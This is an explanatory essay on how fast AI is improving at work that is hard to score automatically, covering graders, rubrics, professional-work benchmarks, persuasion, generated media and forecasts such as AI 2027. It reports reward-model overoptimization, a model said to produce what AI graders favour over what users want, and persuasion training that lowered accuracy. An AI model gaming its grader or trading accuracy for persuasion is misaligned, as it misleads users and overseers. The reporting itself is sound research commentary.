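Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes. A program can score a million attempts at a coding problem for very little money. But an expert might need an hour to judge one market report, and it can take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right.

A model also learns less from unreliable scores. Suppose one method always produces good reports and another always produces bad ones. A grader who is right 95% of the time passes 95% of the good reports and 5% of the bad ones, so the difference soon becomes obvious. If the grader is right only 65% of the time, the pass rates are 65% and 35%, and it takes roughly 40 times as many scores to tell the two methods apart with the same confidence.

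More scores can average out random mistakes, but they can't correct a grader that consistently likes the wrong thing, such as long answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens then. They used one large AI grader as a stand-in for true human judgement and trained smaller graders to imitate it. A model then wrote many answers, and they kept the one that the smaller grader liked best. The gain in true quality followed

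gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the model normally writes, and *α* and *β* depend on the grader. Quality rises until *d* reaches *α*/(2*β*) and then falls. Twice as much selection as that wipes out the whole gain, even though the smaller grader's scores keep going up.

Users of GPT-6.2 Astra describe something similar. According to thezvi, the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. It can solve extremely hard problems and still misjudge what someone asked for.

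Developers can score loosely defined work more easily by using a *rubric*, a list of specific requirements. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and an AI model checked the answers against them. GPT-4o scored 32% and the reasoning model o3 scored 60%. Rubrics let developers train models on work that has no single right answer, although a rubric covers only the qualities its writers thought to include.

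### What carry-over would look like

Training on mathematics might teach habits that help with all kinds of work, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. If so, essays, analyses and business plans should have improved faster once reasoning models arrived, even where developers had no good way to score them. If the habits don't carry over, the gap between checkable work and the rest should keep widening. Rubrics complicate the comparison because they could produce fast gains in the fields developers write them for, even if the habits don't carry over.

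The early evidence about reasoning models can't settle how fast AI is improving at work that cannot be checked automatically. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, described the gains of 2025 as most striking where answers are easy to verify. Their examples included rises from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath. Both tests have answer keys, so the scores don't measure progress on work that lacks one.

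In OpenAI's records, its agents don't always do better at work that can be checked automatically. They did better at communication and analysis than at writing code for serving models. But OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to judge success, and a classifier may accept a plausible summary more readily than code that crashes. TechRadar also lists research judgement and planning experiments as things OpenAI's agents still struggle with.

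### Data analysis

It is easy to check that a statistical test was run correctly, but often hard to check that it was the right test to use. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same football data and asked whether referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. All of them could defend their methods, so a program that compared an AI's answer with one team's would often have marked good work as wrong.

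BLADE, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues (2024), contains several defensible expert analyses for each of 12 research questions. An AI agent gets credit for matching any of the experts' choices about which variables to use, how to transform the data and which model to fit. Agents in 2024 could usually produce a basic analysis but considered far fewer of the reasonable alternatives than the experts did.

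In 2025, the nonprofit FutureHouse published BixBench, which gives agents real biological datasets and almost 300 open questions about them. The agent has to explore the files, choose a method and interpret the result over many steps. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 17% right. When the questions were multiple-choice, they did no better than chance.

Scores rise quickly when the rules for choosing a method are available in writing. DABstep, a benchmark of more than 450 tasks from the payments company Adyen, requires agents to combine tables of transactions with a manual that explains how fees work. The best agent solved under 15% of the hard tasks when the benchmark came out in 2025. In March 2026 Nvidia reported that its agent solved about 90% of them and a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5 solved about two-thirds. Nvidia's agent first worked through sample tasks and built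 a library of reusable functions, so part of its score reflects preparation for this benchmark. Each question also has a single correct answer, so the result is closer to progress in coding than in judgement.

When agents must decide what the data can support, they still make basic mistakes, such as relying on poor or synthetic data in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's researchers told the company they are still better than AI at judging data quality. Some users are more impressed by the newest models. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by thezvi in *AI #196*, considers Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon unbeatable at running an experiment and analysing the results. They pointed out the features that mattered and sometimes suggested follow-ups she hadn't thought of. But she was checking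 an experiment she understood well, and someone who knew less might not notice a bad choice of method.

### Professional work

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then read the request and compare two pieces of work, one by a person and one by an AI, without being told which is which. They decide which is better or whether the two are equally good.

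| Model | Release | As good as the professional's work, or better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 85% |

On the logit scale introduced at the start, the score rose by about 1.2 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by about 3 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Experts' opinions of AI's office work therefore improved faster after mid-2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress sped up only on skills machines can check. However, OpenAI built the test and reported these scores itself, and a company that knows how experts will compare documents can train its models to produce documents they like.

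The percentages also count ties as successes, which raises the models' scores. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 30% would score 70%, but only 55% if each tie counted as half a win. The experts agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, so a difference of two points between models means little. According to thezvi, OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra appear to use a second, internal version of GDPval, which would make newer scores hard to compare with these.

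The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including 3D product models, architectural plans, animations and small games. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, although half took less than 12. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the original study, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, later reached 3.75%.

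In OpenAI's tests, Opus 4.5 matched or beat professionals in about 60% of GDPval comparisons. The freelance projects are about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks. If a project consisted of four seven-hour stretches, each with an independent 60% chance of being good enough, the agent would complete about 13% of projects (0.6⁴). Length could explain a large part of the gap between the two benchmarks, but not all of it.

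Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly end in documents, slides or spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects need video, audio or 3D files that an agent must inspect closely to find its own mistakes. Reviewers described about 46% of the failed work as poor and about 36% as incomplete. In roughly 18% of cases, the agent delivered corrupt, empty or unusable files. Agents did best at editing audio, generating images, writing reports and making simple charts.

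GDPval also puts everything the model needs into one request, so the model doesn't have to work out what the client wants, which is a difficult part of many jobs. When OpenAI tried shorter requests that left out context, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work this out itself. The freelance projects leave more of this work to the model, though neither benchmark includes a client who changes the brief halfway through.

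### Writing and persuasion

thezvi wrote in late November that AI models remain remarkably bad at writing. Piper had been testing whether they could write detective fiction in the style of the 1920s and 1930s. She gave them the lead-up to a scene from an obscure novel and asked what came next, and found that they wrote better when asked to predict the scene than when asked to write it. She rated Astra far ahead of the others, while the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks praised Gemini Neon's writing. Disagreements like this are common because nobody has a consistent series of quality ratings for prose that runs from 2024 to late 2026.

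A controlled study suggests that ordinary training hides some of what models can do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and AI models imitated 50 well-known authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, readers with creative-writing training strongly preferred the human versions (odds ratio 0.13 for quality, where 1 means no preference). When the researchers trained a model further on one author's complete works, such readers preferred the AI versions (odds ratio 1.87). The extra training cost a median of $81 per author and could not have added much general ability, so the bland style of most chatbots seems to come largely from what developers reward. The passages were short, and the study doesn't show that a model can keep a whole novel coherent.

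Persuasion is easier to measure than literary quality, since researchers can ask people what they believe before and after reading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

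*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, made a more demanding comparison. It found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than telling a researcher that one has changed one's mind. The two studies compared AI with different things, so they can't show how fast AI persuasion improved between them. They do show that AI can reach an expert level at work that can't be checked automatically when the work's effect on people is easy to count, although a persuasive argument can still be wrong or badly written.

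### Images, video and audio

Generated media has improved in several ways at once, which makes a single rate hard to define.

| Date | System | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Still images from a written description |
| February 2024 | Sora (OpenAI) | Silent video up to a minute long |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 (Google) | Eight-second clips with matching speech and sound |
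| August 2025 | Genie 3 (Google) | Scenes a user can move through, consistent for a few minutes |
| February 2026 | Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | Clips of up to 15 seconds with several shots and sound, guided by text, images, video and audio |

Most of the recent gains in AI-generated video are in sound and control, such as keeping a character's face the same from one shot to the next. Clips have not steadily become longer.

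Realistic video can also be physically wrong. For *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed simple events, such as objects falling or liquids mixing, and had models continue each video from its opening. They scored the models on how closely the continuations matched the real footage, where 100% is as close as two real recordings of the same event. The best model scored about 30%. Sora produced the most realistic-looking videos of the models tested but had the lowest score, so visual quality and physical accuracy had improved separately.

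Later models improved at related skills. *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Veo 3 drew a valid path through a small maze within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Researchers could check those paths automatically, unlike the look of a video. Success within ten attempts is also weak evidence of how reliable a single attempt is.

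Public rankings of image and video models mostly use votes. People see two results for the same request and pick the better one, and the organisers turn the votes into ratings. A model rated *D* points above another should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings show only how models compare with each other. If every new model beat the last one in 64% of votes, the top rating would rise by 100 points each time, whether voters were noticing a repaired hand or a barely visible change of colour. Voters judge short clips at a glance and rarely check whether a shadow falls the right way.

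Companies can also distort the ratings by testing many versions in private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private models on a popular chatbot ranking before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a random rating error of 10 points, the best-rated one would look about 20 points better than it was.

Whether people can tell generated media from real media is a fixed test of progress, but by 2025 models had almost reached the point where people could only guess. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke and colleagues tested 1,276 people on images, video and audio. Their average accuracy was 51%, against 50% for guessing. Microsoft's Roca and colleagues (2025) found 62% accuracy across about 287,000 judgements of images in an online quiz. For voices, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that people recognised an AI clone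 as fake about 60% of the time, and judged a clone to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time.

In January 2026 the video company Runway reported in *The Turing Reel* that 1,043 people had told its five-second clips from real ones with about 57% accuracy. Cooke's team had used different media and viewers, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether AI video became easier to spot. Viewers are already so close to guessing that the test can't show much further progress. Five-second clips also give them little time to notice errors such as a door that changes place or a glass that never empties.

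### METR's judgement tasks

METR's 20 November capability update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included a few tasks that depend on judgement as well as the longer technical ones. METR chose the judgement tasks because they resemble parts of AI research that would be hard to automate. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

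None of the designs was useful to METR, but newer models came closer. Newsroom America reports that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently clear METR's bar even if its staff wouldn't use it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) adds that there are few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

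Finding no usable designs is less informative when the number of tasks is small. If METR's staff had rated 20 designs and found none usable, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. How to interpret the result also depends on how often a skilled researcher from outside METR would produce a usable design on the first attempt.

METR's results don't establish Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly on work where nobody can say what good looks like. They show a lower level of performance, which rose from clearly below a threshold to slightly above it in one year, but the labels have no unit that can be compared with a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised benchmarks of AI research for leaving out open-ended work, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised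 that the models did badly.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a similar gap at OpenAI, where staff still consider themselves better than the company's AI agents at choosing research directions and judging code and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher was sure of having a better sense of which ideas deserve attention, but not at all sure that this would last.

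### A lower start or a slower pace

Most of the evidence suggests that AI started from a lower level on this kind of work, not that it has improved more slowly. Experts' ratings of AI's office work rose at least as fast after mid-2025 as before, AI overtook skilled people at persuasion, and generated images and voices became hard to tell from real ones. For all these tasks, people can compare finished products or measure the effect on an audience, which gives developers something to train on. There is much less evidence about work where the main difficulty is deciding what to do, and slower progress there remains quite possible. Chakrabarty's results suggest that some weaknesses could disappear quickly if developers found a better training reward, but the failed designs at METR suggest that they haven't yet found one for research judgement.

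Naam thinks AI performance on real work is falling further behind benchmark scores, and Faisal reports that the gap he measures has roughly tripled since June. But his figures come from agents working unaided at AI companies, where much of the work is programming, so they are better evidence about messy work than about work that can't be checked automatically.

Steady improvement is also hard to see in percentage scores near zero. A model that completes 1% of projects and gains one logit of ability a year would complete only 7% after two years, but 36% after four. The rise from 2.5% to 3.75% on the Remote Labor Index is three more projects out of 240, too few to show whether progress is fast or slow. Agents have also become much more capable since Opus 4.5, so its score is a poor guide to how many of the benchmark's projects AI could complete now.

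## How forecasts of faster and slower progress have turned out

AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted in *AI 2027*, the best-known fast forecast, according to two of its authors. People who said in late 2024 and 2025 that AI was levelling off were less accurate, because the best models kept improving quickly. Panels of forecasters predicted some benchmark results well, but they were wrong by a factor of two or three about revenue and public opinion.

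### The pace of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with several colleagues in April 2025. In their scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. This timeline was somewhat faster than their median forecast.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of actual progress with each numerical prediction in the *AI 2027* scenario, so a pace of 50% means that progress was half as fast as predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion about two months later, but OpenAI took about six months, so the pace was roughly a third of what was predicted.

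| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, prefers the lower figure because it is less sure about what a given amount of computing power can achieve than about how much there will be.

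In the scenario, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence starts about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would start 32 months after publication, in late 2027, and end 51 months after, in mid-2029.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. The two grades cover different predictions, because the group had dropped those about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. It judged the scenario's early-2026 chapter, on coding automation, accurate. But China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and AI companies were not secure against their own agents. The biggest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

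One prediction for the end of 2026 also looks too fast. The group's original model implied that if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, AI would by then complete tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with 80% reliability. METR's chart showed Claude Mythos Preview completing 4-hour tasks with that reliability in April. If that length has doubled every 4.2 months since, it is now about 15 hours, an eighth of what the model predicted.

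Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have changed much more. Early in 2026, Second Thoughts noted that the speed-up was only 17% of the scenario's prediction, and that the overall grade mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. By November, the AI Futures Project thought AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Both assessments are less reliable than a revenue figure, because the 17% came mainly from the scenario's authors lowering their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and the November assessment depends on METR's estimate for a single company.

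### Claims of a plateau

In November 2024 Gary Marcus wrote that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns, and Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. A month later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, predicted that progress would get harder in 2025, though he didn't expect it to stall.

Over the following year, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 12 points, about twice the annual gain of models without step-by-step reasoning. The longest time horizon on METR's chart grew from about 40 minutes to more than five hours. Sutskever's narrower claim held up better, since OpenAI's base models hardly improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Forecasters who inferred a general slowdown from the stall in pretraining were wrong because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were still producing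 large gains.

GPT-5's muted reception in August 2025 revived the argument. In *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better. Thirteen months later, the best score on the index was 17 points higher, and the best model solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, up from about 5%.

Greenblatt (2025) argued for longer timelines in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a post on Redwood Research's blog. He had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might produce an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025. That did not happen, although the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. He thought AI was unlikely to complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028.

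That deadline is still a year away, but Greenblatt has since corrected one of his assumptions. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the 4 times he had expected. He also thinks METR's horizons are only two or three times as long as those on ordinary work inside AI companies, and that this gap isn't growing rapidly. Naam thinks the gap is much larger and widening.

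Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. However, the forecast also covers 2027.

### What panels of forecasters expected

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

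| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
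| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for coding and mathematics are less impressive than they look, because OpenAI announced its o3 results while the survey was open. Those results raised the best scores to 71.7% in coding and 24% in mathematics. On Cybench, some respondents guessed too low because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

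An out-of-date starting figure explains only part of the error in the revenue forecast. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion.

These forecasters were an atypical group that the AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and X. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but the group still underestimated revenue by almost half.

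The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has surveyed more cautious groups. Its 2022 tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on earlier questions. They forecast alone, then tried to persuade each other in teams. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

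The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' medians imply about a 40% chance by 2050. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

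### How a forecast can move later while scores rise

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks its users when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on MMLU and on programming problems, and assemble a model car with a robot. During 2025 the median forecast moved from about 2031 to about 2033, even though benchmark scores were rising. By 26 July 2026 it was October 2032. In 2023, the median for an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which requires no robot, was around 2026 or 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028.

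Better benchmark scores don't bring these dates closer if models can already pass the exams and the robot is the hard part. A median can also move later just because time passes. Suppose that at the start of 2025 someone gives a 20% chance of general AI that year, 10% for each of the next four years and 40% for later. The median is the end of 2028. If 2025 passes without general AI, the forecaster has to rescale the remaining 80% to 100%, which moves the median to the end of 2029. This can happen even if benchmark scores rose during 2025 exactly as the forecaster expected.

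### Forecasts after METR's November assessment

Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Their forecasts concern several different events.

| Event | Definition | AI Futures Project forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | August 2026 medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
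| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | November 2026: likely in 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026: 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

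AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then introduced a simple calculation based on how much AI speeds up coding. If the speed-up is *u* today and has to reach *U*, and *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, the wait is

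*D* · log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would give late 2027, and one of 7 months would give early 2029. His estimate of *D* relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, a kind of evidence METR considers very weak. A fuller model that includes AI's effect on its own development gave an earlier date than the simple calculation.

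Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even the group's fastest forecast, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of this by November below 4%. Simple extrapolations now put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median arrival date of February 2027 when limited to simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure.

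Keeping only those futures treats an uncertain estimate as a known fact. METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.24 instead of 1.7. The model gave a 4% chance to a result like the one measured, and error in the measurement probably explains part of that mismatch. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of why the model was wrong highly preliminary, and they drew on other evidence too.

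Mother Jones reports two of the most alarmed reactions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. That is not a median forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, which describes an extrapolation and isn't necessarily her own forecast. She and Christiano are married, so their views are not independent confirmation of each other.

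Some people barely changed their views. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, and says most of the evidence had been available for months. Naam argues that *AI 2027* overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. However, *AI 2027* used METR's scale for its forecast and had acknowledged that real work could be quite different. Other sceptics point to OpenAI's November data, which show only a small increase in the rate of progress. Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February, before the assessment, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

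### Which questions forecasters misjudge

Several of the largest underestimates involve growth that compounds. In 2020 Cotra forecast when there would be enough computing power to train transformative AI. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that she was close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth gives a 3.7-fold gain, while 200% gives a 243-fold gain. Revenue forecasters made a smaller error of the same kind.

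Forecasts of fast progress have often been wrong about how people and institutions would respond. The public did not become as worried as forecasters expected, and China did not centralise its AI projects. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay that also predicted fast progress. It marks as wrong the essay's claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind.

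Success at predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence that someone can forecast AI's wider effects. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected them later. Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think those gains will change the economy slowly. Few of the graded forecasts concern scientific discoveries or economic effects other than revenue, so there is little evidence of how well people predict them.

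Forecasts of distant events are also hard to check before the predicted date. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning, among other things, a system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* argues that this is unlikely and that the company should also have predicted what AI would be able to do before then.
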